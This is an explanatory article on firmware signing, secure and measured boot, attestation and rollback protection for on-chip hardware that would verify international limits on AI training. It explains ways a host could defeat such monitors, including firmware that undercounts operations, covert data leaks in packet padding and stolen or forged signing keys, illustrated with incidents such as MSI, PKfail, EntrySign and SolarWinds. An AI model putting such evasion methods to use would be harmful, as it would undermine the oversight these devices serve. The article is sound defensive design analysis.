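# Firmware signing authority and reproducible builds for treaty verification hardware

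## How firmware decides what a verification device reports

Treaty verification hardware helps one state check whether another is keeping an agreement. Most existing examples, such as radiation detectors, seals and cameras, come from nuclear arms control. Several recent proposals would extend its use to artificial intelligence. Training the most powerful AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so a state that promised to limit such training could let devices in or beside those chips confirm its compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides such an agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. Verification devices are technical mechanisms, but what they report depends on software that people can change long after the treaty takes effect.

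Proposals differ in how much they rely on the devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, provides for continuous on-site verification of chip use and lists on-chip mechanisms among the methods. If the treaty's technical body finds that the available methods cannot give enough assurance, owners must switch their chips off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats security features in the chips as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, power and other analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. A fault in one layer would therefore not necessarily defeat the treaty, though the paper lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of the on-chip layer.

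### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a chip or device and controls it. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) from NIST, the US standards agency. In a device that counts arithmetic operations, the circuits supply raw signals, and the firmware turns them into a total, compares the total with a limit and writes the report. Engineers write firmware as source code, which other engineers can read. A program called a compiler turns the source code into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that the device runs, which is slow to read and requires specialised skills.

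A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short, fixed-length number called the file's hash. The common function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A file that contains only the word "hello" has a SHA-256 hash beginning 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the hash begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can compare hashes over the telephone to check whether they hold the same file, bit for bit, although they can't determine from the hash what the file does.

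A digital signature ties a file to whoever approved it. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows the mechanics:

- The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.
- The file's hash, shrunk for the example, is 5. The signer raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 14. That is the signature, and it travels with the file.
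- The recipient hashes the file again and gets 5, then raises 14 to the power 3, divides by 33 and also gets a remainder of 5. The numbers match, so the signature is good.

If somebody altered the file on the way and its hash became 6, the check would fail, and the forger could not produce a new signature without the secret 7. (With numbers this small anyone could work out the 7. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, and nobody knows how to do it with an ordinary computer.)

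On consumer products, the manufacturer signs each firmware update with its private key, and the device uses the matching public key to check the signature and rejects any update that fails. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adapts this for treaties. In its pseudocode, the device computes the SHA-256 hash of the new binary, ignores duplicate signatures and signatures from anyone not on its list, and accepts the update once enough listed parties have validly signed. A device's signing authority is the person, body or group whose signature it requires. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file, but it is no evidence that the signer read the file or that the code does what it is supposed to do.

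In attestation, the device itself uses its own private key to sign a statement about what code it is running or what it has observed. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Under a treaty, the device would be the attester, and the government doing the checking would fill the other two roles.

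A verifier needs something to compare a device's evidence with, so a March 2026 draft in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* has it obtain trusted reference values as well as fresh evidence. If a device reports that it is running firmware with a certain hash, an inspector can use that report only if they already know which firmware has that hash and how it behaves. A report about observations, such as "these chips performed fewer than so many operations last month", depends even more on the firmware, because the firmware did the counting.

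### The flexHEG design

Much of the thinking about updateable treaty devices for AI concerns the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) develop it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* from a concept by their co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple. In this design, an AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs reports. The circuit can optionally also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

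The guarantee processor runs the verification firmware. To verify a limit on training, each processor would count the floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) that went into a result and send the count along with the result as a signed receipt. Later processors would combine these receipts. The owner could then present a statement that a model took fewer than some number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

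This verifies past use, so it would expose a state that broke the rules but would not prevent the violation. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that somebody got in, is enough for this purpose. Updates can also be voluntary, since each attestation shows which set of guarantees it covers.

Enforcing rules on future use is harder. The firmware includes a ruleset that defines what the AI chip may do, and the guarantee processor blocks anything else. The enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules. Updates can no longer be voluntary, because an owner who disliked a new rule would not install it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might require new firmware at regular intervals, such as every three months, and otherwise stop the chip from working or fall back to a restrictive baseline ruleset.

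Enforcement also makes any flaw more serious. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine a state that secretly finds a way to bypass the firmware on many devices and then refuses to sign any change to the ruleset. It would be the only state not bound by the rules. Partly for this reason, they expect agreements that only verify to be more stable than agreements that enforce.

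Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG, as "requires R&D". Ansari warns that a single guarantee processor is easier to harden than thousands of scattered security blocks but is also a single point of failure. According to Petrie and Aarne, one flexHEG prototype exists and uses fine-grained measurements of power consumption.

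### What the host fears and what the monitor fears

Arms control specialists call the party under inspection the host and the party that checks it the monitor. Papers on AI often use "prover" and "verifier" instead. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put each state in both roles, proving its own compliance while checking everyone else's.

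The host and the monitor both have reason to distrust the device. The host has to let it into a sensitive building, near valuable secrets, and the monitor has to believe what it reports from a building the host controls. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes what the field calls certification and authentication. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. In authentication, the monitor satisfies itself that the equipment gives correct and complete data, and that nobody has altered it to fake compliance. According to Brotz, both amount to showing that the equipment "exhibits the agreed functionality and has no additional functionality".

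The parties can verify much of a simple instrument by inspecting it, with X-rays if necessary. Inspection is not enough for programmable parts, since two identical-looking chips can run different code. Brotz describes two ways to check code. If the parties already trust one copy, they can compare the loaded firmware with it, in full or by hash, and a single wrong bit means failure. Getting a trusted copy in the first place takes a functional comparison, which checks that the source code does what the requirements say and nothing more, and that the binary does what the source code says. Functional comparison is likely to leave some doubt even when everything appears to match, and Brotz found that in many cases the tools for it were still being researched or did not exist.

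Brotz also classifies equipment bought from a third party as belonging to whoever last had sole control of it. By the same reasoning, if one government can install firmware on a device without anyone else's involvement, the device counts as that government's, whoever made the chip.

Aarne and Petrie recall a precedent that gives hosts reason to worry, the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They expect sufficiently suspicious states to insist on a completely new design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) would rather avoid the shared processor. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, they propose a gateway at the edge of a data centre that sends the monitor only hashes of the traffic, with a passive optical splitter on the line so that the host can see everything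 the monitor receives. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The drawback is a narrower view, because the gateway catches results leaving the data centre but does not itself stop a secret computation inside.

### A sound chip that reports falsely

Suppose the factory built the guarantee processor to the agreed design, nobody has opened the enclosure, and the private key has never left the device. If the firmware halves the computation count for jobs with a certain label, the host can train a model under that label with nearly twice the permitted computation, and the device will still sign a report of compliance.

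The signature on the report is valid, because the right device made it with the right key. Attestation of the running code does not help the monitor either, because the firmware with the extra line is the approved version, so its hash matches. Whoever signed that firmware, knowingly or not, decided what the device would report.

A dishonest monitor can use the same method. Cankaya and colleagues describe how a sender can hide messages in padding, the filler bytes in short network packets. Firmware that did this could send pieces of the host's model out of the building inside ordinary reports.

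False firmware is also much easier to spread than false hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker slips *n* bad devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction *p*, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that is 63% for 1,000 bad devices, and the chance of detection grows with each further batch. A single approved firmware file, by contrast, can update all the devices that passed their tests years ago.

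Any plan for shared devices therefore has to answer four questions.

1. **Who signs?** A lone signer can put false firmware on every device, and so can a thief who steals the key. Requiring several rivals to sign (k-of-n approval) makes this harder, at some cost in speed.
2. **What can they check before they sign?** Signers can read source code, but the device runs the binary. Unless they can rebuild the same binary themselves, which is the point of reproducible builds, they are taking someone's word that the two correspond.
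3. **Is everyone running the same version?** Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that agrees to a stricter update in public, secretly signs an extension for the old firmware, and goes on using it in some of its data centres.
4. **Who can change the rules?** This includes the rules about signing. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme an update may alter the list of signers, or the number of signatures that later updates need, so a state that approves one version may be giving up its say over the next.

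### Three blocs and version 13

In a hypothetical case, three blocs, A, B and C, own nearly all the world's large AI data centres. Each of their AI chips sits behind a guarantee processor, and the factory installed all three blocs' public keys in every processor. In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, all three blocs must sign new firmware. Every processor now runs firmware version 12, which expires in three months. This version counts operations, signs reports and blocks any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

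Engineers in Bloc A discover that version 12 misses some operations when work moves between chips. They write version 13, which fixes the counter and also lowers the limit on training runs, a change Bloc A has long wanted.

Bloc A has sent Blocs B and C the source code, the binary and its hash for version 13, and is waiting for their signatures. Bloc B has to ask, as a host, whether version 13 would send anything from its data centres back to Bloc A and, as a monitor, whether it would count accurately in Bloc A's own data centres. Bloc C welcomes the repair but objects to the lower limit, and it can't approve one without the other because both are in the same file.

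## Secure boot and measured boot

If all three blocs sign version 13, each guarantee processor still has to check those signatures and act on the result. Firmware sits in rewritable memory so that it can be updated, which means an engineer with access to Bloc C's data centre could load different firmware the next day. With secure boot, the device refuses to start firmware that lacks valid signatures. With measured boot, the device starts whatever firmware it finds, but first records the firmware's hash where the firmware can't rewrite it, and later reports that record to the monitor.

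### Secure boot

The program that checks signatures is also code, and an attacker could try to replace it. Chip designers therefore put the first program in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory builds into the chip and nobody can rewrite. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source security block for use inside larger chips, gives the steps in detail:

1. The processor starts the ROM. Fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer can burn but nobody can restore, hold a 384-bit hash of a list of the manufacturer's public keys.
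2. New firmware arrives with that list attached. The ROM hashes the list and compares the result with the fuses, so a forger can't simply attach a different key. The one hash can cover as many as 36 keys, and separate fuses let the manufacturer cancel a key it no longer trusts.
3. The ROM checks the signatures on a short header. It needs valid signatures from both the manufacturer and the device's owner.
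4. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each piece of firmware. The ROM recomputes all of these hashes. It also checks that the firmware is not older than the device allows.
5. If everything matches, the ROM starts the first piece of firmware. If anything doesn't, it rejects the whole file. A device in the middle of an update carries on with the firmware it already had, and a device starting from cold runs nothing beyond the ROM.

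*Secure Firmware Update*, guidance from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, advises vendors to sign the entire firmware file. Caliptra's signatures cover only the header, but they still protect the whole file because the header contains a hash of the table, and the table contains a hash of each piece of firmware. An attacker who changed one byte of firmware would have to change the table to match, and then the header, which would invalidate the signatures.

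In many designs, each boot stage checks the signature on the next one before starting it. The *Mask ROM Specification* for OpenTitan, another open-source design, describes a ROM that checks a second-stage program this way and shuts the chip down if the check fails.

Caliptra's double signature is a useful precedent for a treaty. The manufacturer vouches that the firmware is genuine and the owner decides which updates to allow, so either party can block an update. CHIPS Alliance calls this "dual signature verification of equal imposition". However, the scheme was designed for a chip supplier and its customer, who have much more reason to cooperate than Blocs A and C do.

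An attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to disturb its voltage at the exact moment of the signature check so that an invalid signature passes, and designers usually defend against this by repeating the important steps and comparing the results, as Petrie and Aarne note.

### Measured boot

Measured boot needs somewhere safe to keep the record. Many computers and routers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with between eight and 24 registers, each large enough for one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register, which means joining a new measurement to the old value and hashing the two together:

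new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean "joined end to end". Each boot stage hashes the next stage and extends the register with the result before running that stage.

In a toy version, every measurement is a two-digit number, H is the remainder when the joined number is divided by 97, and the register starts at 00.

- The ROM measures the boot loader, a small program that loads the main firmware, and gets 41. Joining 00 and 41 gives 0041, and the remainder is 41.
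- The boot loader measures version 13 and gets 58. Joining 41 and 58 gives 4158, and the remainder is 84. The device will report 84.

Suppose somebody changes one byte of version 13, and its measurement changes from 58 to 07. Joining 41 and 07 gives 4107, and the register ends at 33. A change to the boot loader would also change the final value, even with version 13 intact. If the boot loader's measurement were 12, the register would first hold 12. Joining 12 and 58 would then give 1258, and the register would end at 94.

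The altered firmware is now running and needs the register to read 84. It can't erase the 33, but it can extend the register again. With numbers this small, it could calculate that a further measurement of 82 gives 3382, which leaves a remainder of 84. With a 256-bit hash, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, describes how a network operator can use measured boot to check routers. The operator sends the router a random number, called a nonce. The router's TPM signs the nonce together with its register values, so the router can't reuse an old answer. The private key used for signing never leaves the TPM. The router also sends a log of every piece of code it started, with the hash of each. The log doesn't need to be signed, because the operator can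 recompute the register values from the logged hashes. If they match the signed values, the log is accurate.

On a large operating system, programs start in varying order, and the order affects the final value. There may be no single correct value, so the operator has to go through the log entry by entry. A guarantee processor that always starts the same few pieces of firmware in the same order would have one correct value for each version.

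Nothing measures the ROM code that makes the first measurement, so everyone has to trust it. If an attacker subverts it, the rest of the chain is worthless. The procedure also shows only what the device loaded when it started, so the register would not change if an intruder exploited a bug in version 13 a week later. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running code to other researchers.

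Caliptra partly addresses the related problem of firmware that is swapped and then restored between inspections. Its ROM clears a "current" register at each update, but a "journey" register keeps accumulating measurements until the next cold start. A host that switched firmware and then switched back would leave a trace in the journey register. The host could erase that trace by cutting the power, so a monitor would also want to know how often the device had restarted.

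Fedorkow and colleagues also advise network operators that a device's owner should protect it physically, because a thief who moved a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device might produce reports that look authentic. This advice fails under a treaty, where the owner is the host, the party under suspicion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that states have physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on cheating. They found it unclear how well NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, protects its private key. A host that extracted the key could sign whatever register values the monitor expected. The flexHEG design therefore puts the processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

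### Keys that depend on the code

A TPM is a separate chip that signs for whatever code is running. With the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), the device instead derives its signing key from the code itself.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* defines the two main ingredients. The unique device secret is a random value in the hardware, different for every device, which rewritable software must never be able to read. The compound device identifier is the output, and it represents the combination of this hardware with this software. In Caliptra, the process runs roughly as follows:

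1. The ROM feeds the device secret through a one-way function to make an identity key for the device, then erases its working copy of the secret.
2. It measures the firmware and mixes the measurement into the next derivation. The result is a new key pair that belongs to this firmware on this device.
3. It uses the earlier key to sign a certificate for the new public key, then erases the earlier private key.
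4. It starts the firmware, which has access only to the new private key.

If someone alters version 13, step 2 produces a different key. The altered firmware can still sign reports, but the monitor will see that the signatures don't match version 13's public key. To sign as version 13, it would need the device secret or the earlier private key, and the ROM erased its copies of both before the firmware started.

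The TKey, a USB security key from the Swedish company Tillitis, relies on this method instead of a vendor's signature on the programs it runs. It keeps no programs or private keys in permanent storage. Each time, the user's computer loads a program into the TKey, and the TKey computes, in the notation of slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference:

CDI = blake2s(UDS, blake2s(application), USS)

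Here blake2s is a hash function, UDS is the device secret, and USS is an optional user-supplied secret. The program derives its keys from the result, the CDI. A tampered login program would therefore get the wrong keys, and the server would not recognise them. In a talk at FOSDEM (2025), the developers said they had rejected secure boot because it would run only programs signed by the vendor, and they wanted an open platform.

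Tillitis retains some authority. Its *tkey-verification* explains that the company still provisions each device and that users can check whether theirs is genuine. Under its threat model, Tillitis must not keep a copy of the device secret, because anyone with a copy could compute the keys of any program on that device and sign as approved firmware without running it. A treaty device would face the same risk at the factory. Caliptra lets the owner add its own random bits at its own facility to defend against some supply chain attacks.

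### Reference values as a second signing authority

A monitor compares a device's report with trusted reference values, sometimes called "golden measurements". In the IETF's attestation architecture, a reference value provider, "typically a manufacturer", supplies these values. An endorser, also typically the manufacturer, vouches that the hardware measures and signs properly.

NVIDIA's AI chips are a working example. According to NVIDIA, the company generates the reference values when it builds its drivers and GPU firmware, signs them, and hosts them on its own servers. The values cover the firmware version, hardware configuration and the chip's state during and after start-up, as well as some proprietary data that outsiders can't interpret. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how software on the customer's machine collects signed evidence from the GPU, which either NVIDIA's cloud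 service or a local program compares with the reference values. Another NVIDIA service reports whether the certificate behind a set of reference values is still valid. The customer receives a short list of results. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, these include the driver version and whether the nonce and measurements matched.

Other companies offer verification services, but these don't necessarily provide an independent check. When a customer uses Intel's service to verify a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA's service checks the GPU against NVIDIA's reference values.

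Whoever signs the reference values decides which firmware passes verification. If Bloc A controlled the list of reference values for the guarantee processors, it could write a version of the firmware that undercounts, add the hash to the list, and run that version in its own data centres, and every check would pass. It could also remove an entry to make Bloc B's compliant devices appear to be cheating. Neither would require the key that signs firmware. If a treaty divides the power to sign firmware but takes its reference values from one government or company, that party can bypass the treaty's rules.

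Measured boot allows a remedy. The public keys for secure boot are inside the device, where all parties have to share them, but a monitor keeps its reference values on its own computers, so each of the three blocs could keep its own list. Fedorkow and colleagues let whoever runs the verifier choose who provides the reference values, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that publishing the values for its networking products helps others build their own verifiers. But Bloc B gains very little if it copies its list from Bloc A. To verify independently, it has to check the source code and rebuild the binary itself.

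NVIDIA's attestation service also raises a privacy concern, because NVIDIA collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs. A cloud customer may find that acceptable, but a government that used the service would be telling an American company which chips it has and something about where they are.

### Rollback protection

The signatures on version 12 remain valid after version 13 is approved. If version 12 misses some operations, a host could install version 13 for an inspection and reinstall version 12 afterwards, and the basic signature check would accept it.

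Rollback protection uses a counter that can only increase to stop a device from returning to older firmware with known bugs. Caliptra keeps the counter in fuses, and its ROM rejects firmware with a security version number below the counter. This number is separate from the ordinary release number, so engineers can publish minor releases without blocking a return to earlier ones. In a treaty, the signers would have to agree on which updates raise the security version number. MITRE treats rollback protection as optional for ordinary devices because it can complicate their operation, but it seems necessary for a device whose owner may want to restore a known bug.

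Someone also has to advance the counter. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, considers how to add a licensing rule to AI chips that customers already own. Petrie suggests asking owners to advance the counter when they install the new firmware, then using attestation to confirm that they did. Checking the firmware version alone is not enough, because a device running version 13 could still return to version 12 if its counter had not advanced to 13. Caliptra's measurements include the firmware's security version, the value in the fuses, and whether anyone has turned off the rollback check.

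Caliptra's key ladder adds a second barrier. Suppose the highest possible version is 20. The ROM starts from a secret and applies a one-way function seven times to make the key for version 13, or eight times to make the key for version 12. Version 13 can compute version 12's key by applying the function once more, but version 12 can't reverse the function to get version 13's key. If version 13 encrypted its running total of operations with its own key, older firmware could not read the total.

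These measures stop a device from returning to older firmware, but they don't make it install newer firmware. Suppose Bloc A and Bloc B install version 13, while Bloc C, which disliked the lower limit on training runs, keeps version 12. Bloc C's devices still pass secure boot because their counters remain at 12 and their firmware has valid signatures. Petrie points out that a flaw can be exploited indefinitely on chips last updated before it was fixed. Measured boot would reveal the delay, but ending it requires firmware that expires.

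### Which of the two a treaty needs

The two methods respond differently to the ways in which a device might come to run the wrong firmware.

| Situation | Secure boot alone | Measured boot alone |
|---|---|---|
| The host loads firmware that nobody signed | The device doesn't start it | The device runs it and reports an unknown measurement |
| The host stays on version 12 | The device runs it, and the monitor may not know | The device runs it and reports version 12 |
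| A thief signs false firmware with stolen keys | The device runs it | The device runs it and reports an unknown measurement |
| All the signers approve firmware that miscounts | The device runs it | The device runs it and reports an approved measurement |

Secure boot lets the signers block any code they haven't approved. Measured boot allows the host to run unapproved code, but the monitor can detect this afterwards if it requests reports often enough and treats a missing report as a warning.

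Measured boot provides most of the assurance needed for an agreement that only verifies past use. Training a large model takes months, so a monitor that checks every day would learn of a firmware change long before the run finished. The host also keeps more control than under secure boot, because it can repair an urgent fault without waiting for a rival's signature, and no foreign government can stop the host's chips from starting by withholding one. Petrie and Aarne describe the same tradeoff for software that runs in a protected part of an ordinary processor and keeps a signed record of training. Such a record is hard to falsify, but developers can always use different software that keeps no record.

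Measured boot alone can't enforce a limit on how a chip is used. If the firmware bars a chip from training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a host that can replace the firmware can remove that limit, and an accurate report of the change doesn't stop the run. The device has to refuse the replacement firmware, which requires secure boot with rollback protection, and an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tries to bypass them.

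It is still worth using both methods. If an enforcement treaty relied on secure boot alone, the monitor could not tell which of several signed versions each data centre was running. In a verification treaty, secure boot would stop hostile code from starting on the guarantee processor, where it might try to extract the device's keys. Caliptra combines secure boot, measured boot, DICE and rollback protection in one block.

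Existing AI chips also combine several of these features. Petrie quotes NVIDIA's description of the H100, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. The same generation of chips supports attestation. NVIDIA signs both the firmware and the reference values. Rival states could not adopt this arrangement unchanged, because whoever controlled or compromised NVIDIA's keys could defeat both secure boot and attestation.

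## How a signing authority fails

Secure boot and attestation work only if the signer keeps its private key secret, the device checks signatures correctly, the signed file is the one the signer meant to approve, and no government can make the signer approve something else. The first three conditions have failed in widely used products, and governments have put the fourth in doubt.

### Leaked keys and test keys

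In spring 2023 an extortion group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards. According to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*, the group claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of source code, private keys and firmware, and demanded $4 million. It then began to publish the data. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), of the firmware security company Binarly, report in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the leaked data included four Intel Boot Guard private keys, affecting 116 MSI devices, and 27 firmware signing keys, affecting 57 products.

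Boot Guard is a form of secure boot that, like Caliptra's, relies on a hash of the computer maker's public key held in fuses. Anyone with a leaked private key could sign altered firmware for those models, and Boot Guard would accept it. Intel told BleepingComputer that computer manufacturers, not Intel, generate these keys. An affected machine remains vulnerable whoever generated the key, because the hash in its fuses is very hard to change.

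Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) compared MSI's published firmware with earlier releases and found no malicious code. It also warned that revoking a leaked key can take years, or may be impossible because of the design. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025. A separate leak in 2022 exposed five Boot Guard keys for products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, and in 2025 two more turned up in a firmware update package for Clevo devices.

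This is the kind of failure that k-of-n approval handles best. If each device had required signatures from several organisations that kept their keys in different places, MSI's keys alone would have been useless. Reproducible builds would not have helped, since a thief has no reason to give anyone the source code. A public log would have helped only if devices refused unlogged firmware, because the thief would then have had to publish the forgery. A treaty device would also need spare keys in its fuses and a way to cancel a stolen one, as Caliptra has.

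In the case known as PKfail, the key was never properly secret. UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts most PCs, has a secure boot system with a master key called the Platform Key. American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes start-up firmware for many PC makers, supplied a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK" and expected each maker to replace it, but many didn't. The private half of one test key later appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in a file encrypted with a four-character password.

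Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) scanned tens of thousands of firmware images and found an untrusted Platform Key in more than 10% of them. The oldest affected image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024, and the report listed almost 900 affected devices. After Binarly invited the public to submit firmware, test keys also turned up in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines, according to the conference slides for LABScon's *PKfail* (2024).

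The label had no effect because no software checked for it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that UEFI firmware checks only whether a key is in its own database. AMI told the centre that it provides test keys for development, not production. Phoenix, another firmware supplier, said that every independent firmware vendor has had a partner fail to replace test keys.

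PKfail was easier to repair than the MSI leak because software can replace a Platform Key. Some PC makers issued updates, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool that installs a new key. About eight months after the disclosure, Matrosov and Pagani rescanned Binarly's collection and found no affected devices among those released in 2025.

More signers would not necessarily have prevented PKfail. If a factory installed test keys for Blocs A, B and C in every guarantee processor, the device would appear to need three governments' approval, but one person holding all three keys could sign any firmware. Independent builders would have reproduced the test key, though one might have noticed its label. A log would have made the label public, but someone would still have had to read it. A simpler precaution is for each bloc to read the public keys from a sample of finished devices and compare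 them with its own.

Fewer keys are easier to guard, but each theft affects more devices. Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's. A treaty that used the same three keys on every guarantee processor in the world would have few keys to guard, but each would be very valuable to a thief.

### A flawed signature check

A device with a faulty signature check can accept a forgery even if nobody has stolen the key. Google researchers found such a fault in AMD processors and called it EntrySign. The fault was in the check on updates to microcode, the instructions inside a processor that determine how it carries out each step of a program. AMD signs these updates, and the processor is supposed to reject any others.

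In the toy RSA example, the signature 14 fits any file whose hash is 5, so somebody who could construct a malicious file with that hash could reuse the signature without learning the secret 7. According to Google's account, quoted in Openwall (2025), EntrySign arose because AMD used a function called CMAC in place of an ordinary hash function. CMAC mixes a key into the calculation and is safe only while that key stays secret. AMD had used the example key from a NIST publication, which let the researchers forge updates that the processor accepted.

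To exploit EntrySign, an attacker needed administrator-level control of the machine, and could then change how the processor's instructions behaved. That control is hard to get on a home computer, but the host under a treaty already has it. Cloud customers, like treaty monitors, run programs on machines that somebody else administers. AMD's SEV feature is meant to protect a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others) even from the cloud operator. AMD rated EntrySign as high severity because it could remove that protection.

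AMD's first fixes for server processors date from mid-December 2024, about seven weeks before Google's advisory of 3 February 2025, which Openwall reproduces. That advisory listed processor generations Zen 1 to Zen 4. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds Zen 5 and says that a complete repair needs new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update.

AMD also had to give customers a way to tell which machines had the fix, because they could not otherwise check a cloud operator's claim to have installed it. On some machines, this required updating the SEV firmware as well as the microcode. After the update and a restart, the machine's attestation report shows that the fix is active, and a customer can decline to send data to a machine whose report doesn't show this. AMD has continued to publish values for this purpose. A bulletin from AMD (2026) has columns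 for the version values that should appear in attestation reports and for a "mitigation bit".

A treaty monitor would have to update its reference values in the same way and stop trusting reports from any machine without the fix, because altered microcode might have interfered with those reports. Even a report from a machine with the fix doesn't show whether the host exploited the flaw earlier.

Three signatures would have been no safer than one if the processor had used the same faulty check on all three. Reproducible builds and logs would not have stopped the forgery either, because a forger could load microcode that had never been through the official build or appeared in any log. A review of the checking code before the factory built it into millions of chips might have prevented the forgery, because a rival's engineers could recognise a mistake like a key copied from a public standard.

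### A build altered before signing

SolarWinds, an American company, makes Orion, a set of network management tools used by many large companies and US government agencies. By the company's account in Krebs on Security (2021), intruders first got into its development systems on 4 September 2019. They didn't need to steal the signing key, and they left the source code looking normal. Instead they put a program, which the security company CrowdStrike named Sunspot, on the machines that turned source code into finished software. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* and reports based on it describe how it worked:

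1. Every second, Sunspot checked whether the machine had started to compile Orion.
2. When it had, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attackers.
3. Safeguards in Sunspot kept the altered build from failing, since an error message might have led a developer to investigate.
4. Once the compiler had finished, Sunspot put the original file back.

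SolarWinds then signed the result as it would any other release. Vumetric's *Sunspot malware used to insert backdoor into SolarWinds product* (2021) reports that up to 18,000 customers received the altered updates. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers seem to have been interested in only a few hundred of them, and sent those customers further tools. The operation came to light in December 2020, 15 months after the first break-in.

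Reproducible builds address this failure. If a second organisation had compiled the clean source code on its own machines, it would have produced a binary without the backdoor, and the hash would not have matched that of the released binary. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. That is a sensible fix for one company, but a rival government would want to control at least one of the environments.

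Extra signers would not have helped if they had simply signed the binary SolarWinds sent them. The same could happen with version 13. If a third party had infected Bloc A's build machines, Bloc A could unknowingly send out a binary with hidden code. Engineers in Blocs B and C could read every line of the source code, find nothing wrong, and sign the binary. A log would have listed the altered Orion updates as ordinary releases, so it would have been useful mainly afterwards, to work out who had installed which version.

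### Governments that compel the signer

In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted a version of the phone's system software that removed this limit and the delays between guesses, so that a computer could try every passcode. The FBI needed Apple's cooperation because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed.

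The order allowed Apple to restrict the special version to that phone. Apple refused, arguing that it would be creating a backdoor and that demands for other phones would follow. On 28 March the government dropped the case, saying it had got into the phone with help from an outside party. The court never decided whether the government could force Apple to write and sign the software.

Reproducible builds would not have protected the phone's owner, because Apple would have known exactly what it was signing. A second signer outside the reach of American courts would have protected the owner. This is a strong reason for a treaty to divide approval between governments, not just between companies in one country. If devices could only install firmware listed in a public log, a secret order would have been harder to carry out, since even a version for one phone would have needed an entry. The public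 learned of this order anyway, but a government that wanted to alter the firmware in a rival's data centre would presumably try to keep its order secret.

Suspicion of compelled signing can cause trouble even without a known order. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip it designed for the Chinese market under US export limits, and to supply supporting documents. The regulator pointed out, in TRT World's translation, that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

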